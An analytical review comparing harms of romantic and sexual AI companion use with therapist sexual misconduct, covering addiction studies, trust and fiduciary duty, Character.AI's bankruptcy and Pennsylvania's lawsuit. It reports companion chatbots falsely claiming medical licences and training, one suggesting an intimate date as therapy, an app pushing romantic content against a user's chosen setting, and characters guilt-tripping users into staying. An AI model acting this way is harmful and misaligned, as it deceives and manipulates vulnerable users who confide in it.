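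Studies that follow real companion users over time could help settle which came first, but there are few. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes the earlier evidence as fragmented and much of it as focused on users' immediate emotional reactions. Even a well-designed study would have trouble isolating the effect of one app. Most of the 18 participants in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used more than one companion, and a woman who talks to a Replika boyfriend and several Character.AI characters can't easily tell which affected her.

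### Whether romance is the riskiest role

Comparing chatbot personas might show whether romance adds to the risk. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, attempted this with 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. They used a language model to find 8,207 exchanges in which a user expressed a need and a chatbot responded. The model then identified the role the chatbot played in each, and the researchers grouped these roles into ten categories. The chatbot was a friend in 36% of the exchanges, a romantic partner in 31%, a coach in 13% and a therapist in 5%. They counted soulmates separately from romantic partners, at just under 2%.

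The researchers also used the model to check for six signs of behavioural addiction, adapted from a list by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. With romantic partners, the most common sign was a change in the user's mood (38%), followed by the chatbot dominating the user's thoughts and behaviour (29%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to the rest of life, such as damage to work or relationships, was more typical of other roles (25% for coaches, 19% for guardians and 17% for friends).

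This result is surprising if romance is the dangerous part, but the percentages describe exchanges, not people, and the method finds signs of addiction very readily. One user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and wrote that the conversation had left them blushing and distracted at work. From this the model extracted a benefit (a better mood), a harm (the distraction) and two signs of addiction, though most people would call it a crush. The most common sign of addiction, a change of mood, overlaps with the most common benefit, because anyone who feels better after a conversation can show it.

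The model identified 10,852 harms and 11,245 benefits in the 8,207 exchanges. Human annotators checked a sample of 40 and found that the model's labels for signs of addiction were 80% accurate. The comparison between roles deserves more weight than the totals because the same model labeled the posts about coaches and the posts about lovers. But users who write about an AI coach often discuss work and personal goals, which gives the model more chances to find disruption in their lives.

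The kinds of harm reported also differed by the chatbot's role. Users whose chatbots acted as friends, partners or soulmates more often described emotional upset, crossed boundaries and damage to the relationship, while those with coaches or guardians more often complained about safety or inappropriate control. Romance may therefore affect the kind of harm without making harm more likely.

### Compulsive use, with and without sex

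*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots. Of these, 197 mentioned symptoms. The most common was preoccupation with the chatbot (109), followed by conflict with other activities (63), trouble managing emotions (47), relapse after trying to cut down (45) and distress when unable to use it (38).

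The "AI genie" of the title is the researchers' name for what they think draws people in: a chatbot gives users exactly what they want for almost no effort. They found three patterns of use:

- escapist role-play, in which the user becomes absorbed in a fictional world (125 cases);
- pseudosocial companionship, in which the user becomes attached to a chatbot as if to a real person (86);
- the epistemic rabbit hole, in which the user cannot stop asking questions (13).

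Sexual use appeared in 23 posts. Shen and colleagues do not count it as a fourth pattern, because it was not strongly connected with any one of the three. Some of these users wanted more than arousal. One had developed a compulsion to masturbate with erotic chatbots and remembered feeling included by the character. Another downloaded an app in a doctor's waiting room and acted out a violent sexual scene for 25 minutes. This person enjoyed it but felt guilty and sick afterwards and deleted the app.

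Guilt is also on Pope's list of reactions to sex with a therapist, but the resemblance may be superficial. The client feels guilty about something a professional did to her, whereas the user in the waiting room may have been ashamed of the fantasy itself and might have felt the same after reading a violent erotic story.

Reports from people who had tried to stop also suggest that the patterns have different causes. Making real connections helped all four attached users who reported trying it, but none of the three who were absorbed in role-play. The role-play users did better with hobbies or another outlet for their stories, such as writing. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that some people become dependent on the companionship and others on the story. Removing sexual content from an app might do little for either group.

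Critics have questioned whether chatbot addiction exists, since there is little evidence that it impairs people's lives. Shen and colleagues respond with cases that include users who neglected schoolwork or could not return to old hobbies. These cases are fair evidence that such impairment happens, but they can't show how often, because the researchers selected posts in which people had already said they were addicted.

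Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, surveyed 344 Character.AI users in January 2025. She placed 265 (77%) under the theme of lost control and addictive behaviour, and 104 (30%) under sexual role-play that became extreme or re-enacted a trauma. One respondent had become addicted to recreating the feelings of a past trauma in scenes they could fully control. Another reported a much healthier attitude to sexual material since giving up the app.

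Bhat advertised the survey on two Reddit forums, one of them for people trying to recover from using Character.AI, so these percentages are not rates of harm among the platform's users. She coded the answers alone and did not ask for ages or other personal details. One of her themes, covering 219 people, includes both those who practised emotional skills with a chatbot and those who gave up on people because of it, so its total mixes good and bad outcomes.

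Earlier trauma also makes it harder to tell whether chatbot use causes distress, much as childhood abuse does in the research on therapists. Someone who re-enacts a trauma with a chatbot was suffering before they used it. The scenes might make the suffering worse, or they might be a symptom that would have taken another form without the chatbot. One of Bhat's respondents said they also escaped into books and writing, and wondered what difference deleting the app had made.

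### Users who look after the chatbot

Some users stay because they feel responsible for the chatbot. Laestadius and colleagues described this in a study of Reddit posts in 2022, when Replika was much less fluent. Users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, which they had to attend to. Several of Bhat's respondents described similar feelings about Character.AI. One felt guilty about leaving, as though abandoning somebody. Another could not leave a character who had said he would be lonely and wait forever, despite knowing he wasn't real.

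This resembles two reactions on Pope's list, the wish to protect an offending therapist and the reversal of roles. A chatbot has no professional role to reverse, but a user who came for comfort and now stays to comfort the chatbot has been through something similar. This can happen without romance, since a friend persona can also claim to be lonely.

A client who keeps quiet to save her therapist's career is protecting a real person from punishment, whereas a user who stays with a lonely character protects nobody, and may know it. That might make leaving easier, though it evidently did not for the respondent who loved the character and expected to miss him.

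Attachment can also cause distress when the relationship itself has not gone wrong. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 posts by Replika users and 4,401 comments. They found attachments like those to a partner or close friend, and strong reactions when an update or fault changed the chatbot's behaviour. Some of the distress users described may therefore come from losing a companion they valued, and that distress is weak evidence that having the companion was bad for them.

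### Comfort and sexual exploration

Most of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) believed that their romances with chatbots had done them good. They felt that their companions understood, validated and supported them, and some gained confidence from this. One man who had fallen out with a close friend gradually felt better by talking to his companion. A woman found that hers made her more emotionally stable and helped her keep taking her medication. Participants already in therapy turned to their companions between sessions.

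Chatbots also let people explore sex and identity in private. One of Bhat's respondents was comfortable being queer only with a particular character, and another had desires they did not know where else to act out. Shen and colleagues point out that telling a chatbot about an unusual sexual interest carries less risk of shame than telling a person. Some users in their data had looked for such material on pornography sites and not found it. This privacy may also help keep some people in a habit they want to break.

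Romantic chatbot use can both help and harm the same person, so classifying them as only helped or only harmed would be a mistake. A respondent to Bhat's survey said that the chats had kept them from hurting themselves on some nights, and that needing something unreal so much was frightening.

Accounts of benefit may make AI romance look more helpful than it is. People who volunteer to discuss one may be those it suited, and someone who starts using a chatbot at the worst point of a crisis will often feel better later anyway. But the posts about addiction also come from self-selected people, so doubting only the accounts of benefit would repeat, in reverse, the double standard that Pope found in the older writing on incest.

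Users are the best judges of whether a conversation comforted them, but they may misjudge its lasting effects. In the trial of Replika, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported more favourable effects on their social lives (the correlation was 0.71 by day 21). Their scores on a standard social health questionnaire showed no such pattern. Either the questionnaire missed a real improvement or these users credited Replika with an improvement that had not happened.

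### How the evidence compares with that on therapists

The two bodies of research have nearly opposite weaknesses.

| Study | Who or what it covers | Comparison | Period | Who judged the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and Vetter | 958 patients who had sex with an earlier therapist | None | Until the psychologist last saw the patient | Later therapists |
| Luepker | 55 women from a clinic for victims of misconduct | Their own earlier lives, from memory | Years | The women |
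| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults using ChatGPT | Other voices and topics | Four weeks | The users, by questionnaire |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 adults using Replika or playing word games | Word games | Three weeks | The users, by questionnaire |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 8,207 exchanges described on Reddit | Other chatbot roles | Not fixed | A language model |
| Shen and colleagues | 334 posts and comments about addiction | Other patterns of use | Not fixed | The users, then three coders |
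| Bhat | 344 Character.AI users | None | One survey | The users, then one researcher |

The chatbot trials are much better designed than any of the research on therapists. They assigned people at random and measured them before and after, so the results did not depend on participants remembering how they used to feel. But being paid by researchers to discuss gratitude with ChatGPT for five minutes a day is very different from being in love with a Replika. The therapy studies, despite their weaker designs, did examine people who had experienced the misconduct.

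Short follow-up is another difficulty. Pope and Vetter noted that harm from a therapist can take years to appear, and Luepker's respondents described years of treatment afterwards. A trial that ends after three or four weeks would miss any harm that develops slowly, as well as the end of the relationship, which may be the worst part.

Therapists who treated patients after another therapist's sexual misconduct could question them about the harm, but might share the profession's conviction that sex between therapist and patient always does damage. The language model that judged harm in *Frictionless Love* had only the text of a post, with no way to check with the user whether being distracted at work had mattered. Questionnaires avoid both problems, but they record small shifts in a score rather than events such as a suicide attempt or a hospital stay.

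Bhat's survey has a similar bias to Luepker's, since both researchers looked for people in places where serious cases collect.

The percentages from the two literatures are shares of different things, so comparing them does not show whether chatbots are more or less harmful than therapist sexual misconduct. The 90% in Pope and Vetter is a share of the patients whom later therapists knew about. Bhat's 77% is a share of people who answered a survey on Reddit. The 38% for romantic partners in *Frictionless Love* is a share of exchanges, and one user may have written about several.

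The chatbot research establishes that some users lose control of their use and some find comfort in it, and that these are often the same people. It doesn't establish which outcome is more common among those who use chatbots for romance, or whether the erotic scenes make any difference. It offers even less evidence about users who believe that a persona is a real therapist. *Frictionless Love* uses "therapist" to describe how a chatbot behaved in an exchange, and a user who receives that kind of advice may know that it didn't come from a qualified person.

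## Whether a chatbot or its maker can betray a user's trust

A user who mistakes a chatbot for a real therapist may trust it as a client would. When a therapist has sex with a client, betrayal of that trust is an obvious possible cause of the harm, and it could explain why the sex so often does more damage than an ordinary affair that ends badly. Betrayal could also explain harm from a companion app, but only if anyone involved in the app can betray the user.

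A therapist betrays his client when he accepts her trust and then uses it against her. If he gives poor advice or cancels a month of sessions, he disappoints her rather than betrays her, because something she was counting on doesn't happen. Disappointment can hurt just as badly, but betrayal also makes her wonder which of his earlier kindnesses were sincere.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust, which depends on someone's goodwill towards us, from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but they could not have accused him of betraying them, because they relied only on his habits.

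Trusting someone also usually means giving them something you care about and letting them decide how to look after it. A therapy client tells her therapist secrets and relies on the therapist for some judgements about what is good for her. The therapist has a great deal of discretion, because the client may not be able to tell good treatment from bad until long afterwards.

In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley explained trust in terms of commitment instead of goodwill. On her account, we trust someone when we rely on them to do what we believe they have committed to doing. This fits therapy better, because most of the offending therapists Gabbard saw had been convinced that they were acting for the patient's good. They may have had plenty of goodwill, but they still broke their commitment. Hawley's account is also easier to apply to companies, which can make commitments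 whether or not they can feel goodwill.

Users rely on an app's servers much as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time. A fault that takes the app offline for an evening disappoints users but does not betray them, because only someone who has made a commitment to them can do that.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can trust objects, because to trust something is to stop questioning it. A climber can trust a rope and feel betrayed when it snaps. This describes some companion users well, since a person who confides in a chatbot every night may have stopped asking whether it is good for them. But if anyone wronged the climber, it was the manufacturer who sold the rope as safe, not the rope itself.

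### The therapist as a fiduciary

Lawyers call someone in a therapist's position a fiduciary, a person with a duty to act in the interest of those who entrust themselves to them. The usual examples are trustees, guardians and lawyers. Fiduciaries owe loyalty as well as competence. They may not use their position for their own gain, even if the other person seems to lose nothing, because that person can rarely check what they are doing. In *Roy v. Hartogs*, the 1975 case of the psychiatrist who used intercourse as a treatment, the New York court compared psychiatrist and patient to guardian and ward.

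The argument that sex with a client is a harmful betrayal depends on four claims:

- the client entrusts herself to someone who has a duty to act for her good;
- the therapist knows this;
- he uses her trust to obtain sex;
- the breach of trust injures her in addition to anything the sex does.

Betrayal requires the therapist to know that the client trusts him, because someone who does not know he is trusted may let a person down but can hardly betray her. Therapists cannot plead ignorance, since they learn from their training and ethics codes what clients entrust to them.

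A therapist who uses a client's trust to obtain sex betrays her even if she comes to no harm. Whether the betrayal injures her is a separate, psychological question, which surveys of clients' later therapists did not settle.

### Whether betrayal adds an injury

The psychologist Jennifer Freyd proposed betrayal trauma theory in the 1990s to explain why some people seem to forget being abused as children. People who notice a betrayal normally withdraw from the betrayer, but a child needs her parent for food and protection. According to Freyd, the child's mind therefore keeps the parent's abuse out of awareness. Freyd and her colleagues later argued that abuse by someone the victim depends on damages health more than equally frightening events without betrayal.

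The theory would explain why some clients protect the therapist or insist for years that the affair was a romance, but it is hard to test on them. If a client's distress is treated as evidence of betrayal and her lack of distress as blindness to it, nothing she could report would count against the theory.

The evidence that people forget abuse is weak. In *Betrayal Trauma Theory* (2007), the psychologist Richard McNally argued that people who go years without thinking about abuse, or choose not to mention it, have not necessarily lost the memory. Gail Goodman and colleagues (2003) questioned 175 people whose childhood sexual abuse had led to legal proceedings more than a decade earlier, and 81% reported the abuse.

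The claim that betrayal makes trauma more damaging has more support than the claim about forgetting, and does not depend on it. Freyd, Klest and Allard (2005) studied about 100 adults with chronic health problems. Those who had experienced more trauma involving betrayal reported more physical illness, anxiety and depression. However, abuse by a parent often starts earlier and lasts longer than abuse by a stranger, and it tends to happen in families with other troubles, so the betrayal itself may not have made these people ill.

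Organisations may add to an injury in the same way. Carly Smith and Freyd (2013) surveyed 345 women at a university, many of whom had had unwanted sexual experiences. Some of these women also felt that an institution had failed them, for instance by making the experience hard to report. They had more anxiety, dissociation and sexual difficulties than the others. The direction of cause is uncertain here too, because a more distressed woman has more reason to ask an institution for help, and so more chances to be refused.

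In experiments, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) found that people reacted more strongly to a bad act when the offender had a duty to protect the victim. Many also preferred a less effective airbag to a more effective one that had a tiny chance of killing the driver by its own force. People therefore seem to mind betrayal separately from its consequences, and they can react this way to a product. But hypothetical choices between airbags are weak evidence that betrayal by a product can cause lasting psychological injury.

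The most useful comparison for therapy comes from a very small 1984 study by Feldman-Summers and Jones. Women who had had sex with a therapist were more mistrustful and had more symptoms than therapy clients who had not, but they differed little from women who had had sex with another kind of health practitioner. This suggests that the breach of trust in a professional is the important factor, whatever the profession. Betrayal probably adds to the harm of therapist sexual misconduct, though nobody knows how much.

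### Software has no duty to break

A chatbot cannot betray a user's trust. It has no duties, because it cannot understand or accept them, and it does not know that anyone depends on it. Kindroid, a companion-app company, made a similar point to Spotlight PA after one of its characters gave a false medical licence number (*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, 2026). The company said the model generates a made-up number to suit the role, as it would a fictional patient history, and cannot check the state's register.

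This shows that the chatbot does no wrong, but the user could still be injured. Believing that she has been betrayed may be enough to harm her. A woman who wrongly believes that her husband has had an affair suffers much as she would if he had, and a user who believes that a trusted companion has turned on her might suffer in the same way.

Some users could come close to such a belief even if they know how chatbots work. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) review decades of research in which people applied social rules to computers without thinking the computers were human. Lonely people are especially inclined to see machines as human. The three researchers also used Replika for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept journals. They all knew the program had no intentions but caught themselves wondering about its motives. One asked whether the chatbot was being sarcastic, and was sure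 a moment later that it was not.

A passing thought of that kind is much weaker than a sense of betrayal, and these were sceptical academics working on a research project. One of them wrote that the conversation did not feel real at all. No study appears to have tested whether people feel as betrayed by a chatbot as by a person who treats them the same way.

### What the company promised

The company behind the app can make promises, and its staff can know that users depend on them. Monti and colleagues quote Replika's home page, which advertised "The AI companion who cares" and "Always on your side". Always being on someone's side is nearly what a fiduciary's duty of loyalty requires. The website also offered help with calming anxiety and learning coping skills, and the terms of service called the product a "self-help program".

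On this view, Luka acts through the chatbot as a person acts through a letter. Luka invites people to confide in a character it designed and decides what that character may do next. If the company used that confidence to draw a lonely person into a sexual relationship he did not want, it could meet the conditions for betrayal. The knowledge and decisions would be spread across many employees, some of whom never see a conversation, but people routinely hold companies to their promises without finding one employee who knew everything.

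An advertising slogan is a weak promise, though. Courts generally treat vague boasts as puffery, meaning talk that no reasonable customer takes literally. Luka also describes its product more modestly when challenged. It told Spotlight PA that Replika "is not a medical triage service and has never offered itself as one". That is consistent with the website's offer to calm users' anxiety, which is not triage. But a lonely person could reasonably expect more from a chatbot advertised as a companion who cares than from a coffee brand advertised as caring.

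Even if the slogans count as promises, a company that sells romance keeps them when its chatbot begins an erotic scene. A therapist promises to keep sex out of the treatment, but the company made no such promise to the user who chose a boyfriend from a menu.

This answer seems right for the user who chose a lover, at least about the scene itself. Baier proposed that trust is morally sound if it would survive each side's learning what the other is counting on. This user already knows that the company is counting on her subscription, and she likes the product anyway. Luka could still betray her, for example by mishandling what she disclosed during the scenes. Many Replika users felt betrayed in 2023, when the company removed erotic role-play.

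If the divorced man who wanted a friend began the romance himself, Luka has not betrayed him, though it may have taken advantage of him and he may come to regret the relationship. A therapist would have to refuse him, because keeping that boundary is part of what a therapist agrees to do. Luka never agreed to refuse, and it openly sells romantic settings.

The app may also introduce romance when the user hasn't asked for it. One of the three researchers had left the relationship setting on "friend" and, when the chatbot offered a selfie, chose an ordinary one over a romantic one. The app sent a blurred romantic picture anyway, with an invitation to upgrade. A setting the user has chosen is a more definite commitment than a slogan, so this was a small breach. It happened in 2023, to one person on a free account. A man who had spent weeks discussing his divorce with the chatbot would have entrusted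 far more to it and might find the same picture much harder to dismiss.

### Information fiduciaries and the sale of Character.AI

The law could impose a duty even on companies that have made no promises to their users. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that some digital companies resemble doctors and lawyers, because people give them sensitive information, depend on them and cannot see what they do with it. Balkin would make such companies information fiduciaries, with duties narrower than a doctor's. They could still earn money from their users but could not win people's trust and then use their information against them.

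Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company earns more when people use its product compulsively, the directors cannot be loyal to both shareholders and users. Balkin answers that shareholders' interests have never entitled a company to break the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority. That deals with the formal conflict, but the company would still be tempted to encourage compulsive use. A court would find it hard to tell whether a company had made its chatbot affectionate because users enjoy affection or because affection keeps them paying.

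Users have little protection without such a duty, as the bankruptcy of Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, shows. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its privacy policy allowed it to disclose chat transcripts and voice recordings in connection with a sale, CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Delaware and more than 20 other states asked for safeguards for private conversations in any sale, according to WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

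On 2 December, Character Technologies announced that a new company called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). According to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand and business*, the buyer would receive user information so that people could keep their accounts, but it would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Character Technologies insisted that this was not a sale of data to a data buyer.

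A therapist who retires may also pass her files to a successor, but the successor takes on a professional duty of confidentiality with them. Character.AI's users must depend mainly on the new owner's privacy policy, consumer law and any conditions the court sets. Someone who told a character about a sexual fantasy may not have imagined that a buyer could obtain the conversation.

Balkin's proposal would protect the record of an erotic scene, but a scene the user had asked for would not itself be a breach of trust. The proposal therefore could not by itself justify treating companion apps as therapists.

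### The psychiatrist called Emilie

Neither of these two users thinks a clinician is present. The case for betrayal is stronger when a user believes one is. The best-documented example of a chatbot posing as a clinician comes from a lawsuit Pennsylvania filed on 1 May 2026. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a department investigator opened a free Character.AI account and searched for "psychiatry". He found many characters and chose one called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

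The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character, Emilie, mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess if medication might help, she replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." She claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years and to be registered in Britain. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, she claimed to be licensed there too and gave an invalid licence number. By 17 April the platform had recorded about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie.

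The state argues that the company practised medicine unlawfully by letting a character present itself as a licensed doctor. According to the Shapiro Administration, the governor's office, the state has asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act does not require the state to show that anyone was injured. The investigator was testing the platform and was not deceived, and the complaint identifies no patient who was. A ruling for Pennsylvania would therefore establish that the company broke a licensing law, but it would not settle whether any user had trusted Emilie or felt betrayed.

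Character Technologies declined to discuss the suit but defended its platform in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. The company said that its characters are created by users, fictional and meant for entertainment. It said every chat includes a disclaimer that the character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction, along with further disclaimers against relying on characters for professional advice.

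Lawyers writing about the case doubt that this will be enough. According to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), merely using a protected title or claiming to be licensed may be an offence in many states, so the chatbot's statements could matter as much as the company's intentions. In TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*, the health-care lawyer Jordan Cohen predicted that the company would invoke Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He thought courts might hesitate to apply it, because a company that tunes a model and writes its instructions does more than host other people's words.

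No court appears to have ruled on these arguments. The suit was still pending in August 2026 (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026, *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks*), and Holland & Knight mentioned no decision when it reviewed the case on 9 November. Bankruptcy suspends most lawsuits against a company, but usually not a state's suits to enforce its regulations. The planned sale may matter more, because Character Technologies wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, and Pennsylvania might have to pursue the new owner separately. In early December, the sale still needed a judge's approval, and a hearing was due the following Monday, CNA reported in *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

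### Whether a disclaimer defeats trust

According to the law firm Dechert, part of the company's defence is that users who have been told an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably say they relied on it. This argument is convincing when the user invented the doctor, because that user knows the doctor isn't real. In Spotlight PA's tests, a Replika chatbot at first declined to give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It supplied a false licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor.

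Ready-made characters are a harder case because a user who finds one through a search has not written its claims. On Talkie, another role-playing app, the reporter found "Dr. Jenna", a character with more than 1,300 followers. The chatbot suggested that the reporter's symptoms could be due to depression, claimed five years of medical practice and gave its licence number as 12345.

The character also contradicts the disclaimer when users most need the truth. People who are sure that Emilie is fictional have little reason to ask for her licence number, except as part of the game. Those who ask in earnest are probably unsure, and the specific answer they receive leads them to the wrong conclusion. Character.AI's software kept Emilie in role, whereas an actor playing a doctor would step out of the part if somebody in the audience collapsed and asked him for help.

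Spotlight PA reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed doctors under the same circumstances in which characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi did. These were a reporter's tests and don't measure how often chatbots make such claims, but they show that companies can prevent them. A company that knows its characters make these claims and does nothing has chosen to let them contradict its own disclaimer. The failure might have been carelessness before anyone complained, but that excuse gets weaker with each complaint.

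It is unclear how many users the disclaimers reach. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that she was not convinced they got through, but she offered no measurement. Monti and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a language model's information to be more accurate and less risky when it came with human-like cues. A chatbot playing a named psychiatrist who asks how the user has been sleeping gives many such cues, which a small-print disclaimer lacks.

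People who believe the disclaimer may still trust the chatbot. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. She knew no therapist was present, but she evidently found the conversation private enough to want to be alone. Bhat's respondent who could not leave a lonely character also knew that the character wasn't real.

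A disclaimer can therefore correct a false belief about who is writing without ending the user's attachment or releasing the company from its responsibility for what the user confides. It also can't help the users who matter most here, those who believe that Emilie is a psychiatrist, because they have missed or disbelieved it. According to Dechert, a bill that passed the New York Senate in May 2026 would likewise prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine.

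If such a character turned sexual, its user would have the strongest claim of the three to have been betrayed. The user would have confided in an apparent clinician for treatment, and would experience the change as a therapist's client does. The company would still be less guilty than a therapist, because it did not accept the user as a patient and may not have known about the conversation. It allowed a false claim that it could have prevented, so it is more like a hospital that lets an impostor see patients than a doctor who seduces one.

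### Therapist personas that turned romantic

The evidence that this happens is anecdotal. Pennsylvania does not allege in its complaint that Emilie flirted with the investigator. In 2025 the Boston psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as troubled teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots, and *Time* magazine reported that one chatbot, acting as a therapist, had suggested an intimate date as a treatment for violent urges. A real therapist who proposed this would risk losing their licence. But Clark, like Pennsylvania's investigator, was testing chatbots, so the incident cannot show how a real patient would have reacted to the suggestion.

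In her lawsuit over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, Megan Garcia alleged that he had used Character.AI characters presented as therapists and had also become deeply involved with a separate, romantic character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. The case is sometimes described as though these were one character. A boy who moves between them may not keep their roles apart, but that differs from having a trusted therapist make advances. Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing deal with the company, agreed to settle in early 2026, so her claims never went to trial.

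The larger studies of companion users do not show how often conversations that begin as therapy become romantic or sexual. Agarwal and colleagues labelled the chatbot's role in separate exchanges on Reddit, a method that would miss a shift from therapy to romance over several weeks. Companies could use their records to count the conversations with characters described as therapists that later became sexual, but none appears to have published such a count.

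## Why a client's consent does not count, and whether a user's does

Adults are normally free to choose their sexual partners, so a rule that ignores a client's consent needs a justification. The usual one, which Courtois gives for ISTSS, is that the client's consent is invalid because the relationship is so unequal. If a lonely person's consent to an erotic scene with a chatbot is also invalid, then users' requests for such scenes do little to excuse the companies that supply them.

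In *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, Rees and Ichikawa (2024) describe consent as permission for something a person would otherwise have a right against. A patient who agrees to an operation permits the surgeon to cut her. The permission is valid only if she understands well enough what she is agreeing to and is not under serious duress. The four main reasons to doubt that a client's agreement to sex is valid are that her feelings may come from transference, she needs the therapist for treatment, he knows her secrets, and she is often in distress. A chatbot user could be in one of these positions but not the others.

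### Love that therapy produces

In transference, a client redirects feelings formed in earlier relationships on to the therapist. Holohan and Fiske (2021), in *Like I'm Talking to a Real Person*, imagine a woman whose therapist has a haircut or a tone of voice like her father's. She gets on badly with her father, and she begins to resist the therapist in the same way, perhaps without meaning to.

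In *Observations on Transference-Love* (1915), Freud told doctors not to feel proud when a patient fell in love with them, because the treatment had produced the love. He claimed that if she moved to a second doctor and then a third, she would without fail fall in love with them too, but he gave no count of cases.

In 1988 Coleman, whom Rees and Ichikawa quote, used transference to argue that students do not consent to sex with their professors. Coleman reasoned that a student who is unaware of her motives has agreed to sex with an idealised person she created, not the real professor. The argument fits therapy even better, because therapists expect transference and many work with it deliberately.

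The best objection to the claim that transference invalidates a patient's consent is in Freud's own paper. He considered telling the patient that her love was not genuine because it repeated her childhood reactions, but he decided that this was not the whole truth. He thought that all love repeats earlier love, and that a patient's is at most slightly less free than other people's. If this repetition were enough to invalidate her consent, nearly everyone's consent to a relationship would be invalid too.

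Freud therefore defended the ban instead by arguing that the doctor evokes the patient's love by starting the treatment, much as a physician has a patient undress for an examination, and must not take personal advantage of it. He wrote that "the patient's willingness makes no difference", except to put the whole responsibility on the analyst. He also thought that an affair would ruin the treatment, because the patient would repeat her old patterns instead of understanding them. This reasoning forbids the affair even if her consent is as valid as anyone's.

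### Needing the therapist

A client who refuses her therapist's sexual advances may lose her treatment, or fear that she will. If she agrees in order to keep something she badly needs, her choice is not free.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Norberg v. Wynrib* (1992) concerned this kind of pressure, though the defendant was a physician. Laura Norberg was addicted to a prescription drug. Her doctor, Morris Wynrib, suggested that she have sex with him in return for it, and she gave in. The courts of British Columbia ruled against her. According to WikiEducator, the province's Court of Appeal held that her addiction had not taken away her ability to consent, since she was not under the influence when she agreed.

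The Supreme Court reversed this. Justice La Forest set out a two-step test, quoted in Alexi's *consent to sexual assault*, in which a court looks first for an inequality between the parties and then for proof of exploitation. Other judges also found for Norberg but relied on the doctor's duties to his patient. Justice McLachlin held that the doctor had broken a fiduciary duty.

Needing something from a person does not usually invalidate consent to sex with them. Many people rely on a spouse for money or a home and can still consent, and most therapy clients could find another therapist more easily than an addict could go without a drug. La Forest's second step allows for this by requiring more than inequality. Dependence is a strong reason to discount a client's consent when the therapist makes sex a condition of treatment, or when the client has good reason to think he will. Dependence is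 a much weaker reason when she could leave without losing much.

### Secrets and distress

After a few months of sessions, a therapist may know what his client is lonely for, how earlier partners won her over and what she finds hard to refuse. He can use this to seduce her, and she knows too little about him to notice.

Spouses and old friends also know such things, and nobody thinks that this makes sex between them non-consensual. Unlike a therapist and client, they usually confide in each other. Even so, a therapist could know all this and never use it, so the argument shows only that he could easily manipulate her.

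Deception is a stronger reason to discount consent than knowledge alone. The philosopher Tom Dougherty holds that someone who conceals a "dealbreaker", a fact that would have made the other person refuse, gets no morally valid consent. On this view, a client who agrees to sex only because her psychiatrist calls it treatment has not validly consented, even if she is calm and well informed about everything else. *How not to think about deceptive sex* disputes Dougherty's view.

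Distress is the most familiar reason for discounting a client's consent, but it is not sufficient on its own. *A Cautionary Tale About Boundary Violations in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy and Psychoanalysis* describes patients as coming to therapists "because they are at vulnerable points in their lives", and someone desperate for comfort may accept it in a form she would otherwise refuse. But people in distress often make serious decisions. If a widow starts a new relationship a month after the funeral, her friends may worry, but they will not say that she is incapable of consent. Some clients also come to therapy for problems such as a fear of flying and are not in great distress.

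### Whether the ban is paternalistic

The ban covers every client, although none of these reasons applies to all of them. It seems insulting to tell a competent woman of 45 that her consent doesn't count because she is in therapy, and it still seems insulting after the affair has ended. Rees and Ichikawa argue that people in similar positions face an unfair choice. They can deny that anyone wronged them, or they can accept that they were not full agents in their own sexual lives, which Rees and Ichikawa call "agential demotion".

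They discuss a 20-year-old student whose professor notices her infatuation, encourages it and begins an affair with her. In their view, she consents but he still seriously wrongs her. They point out that people who want universities to ban such affairs rarely want the professor prosecuted for rape, which would be the right response if the student had not consented.

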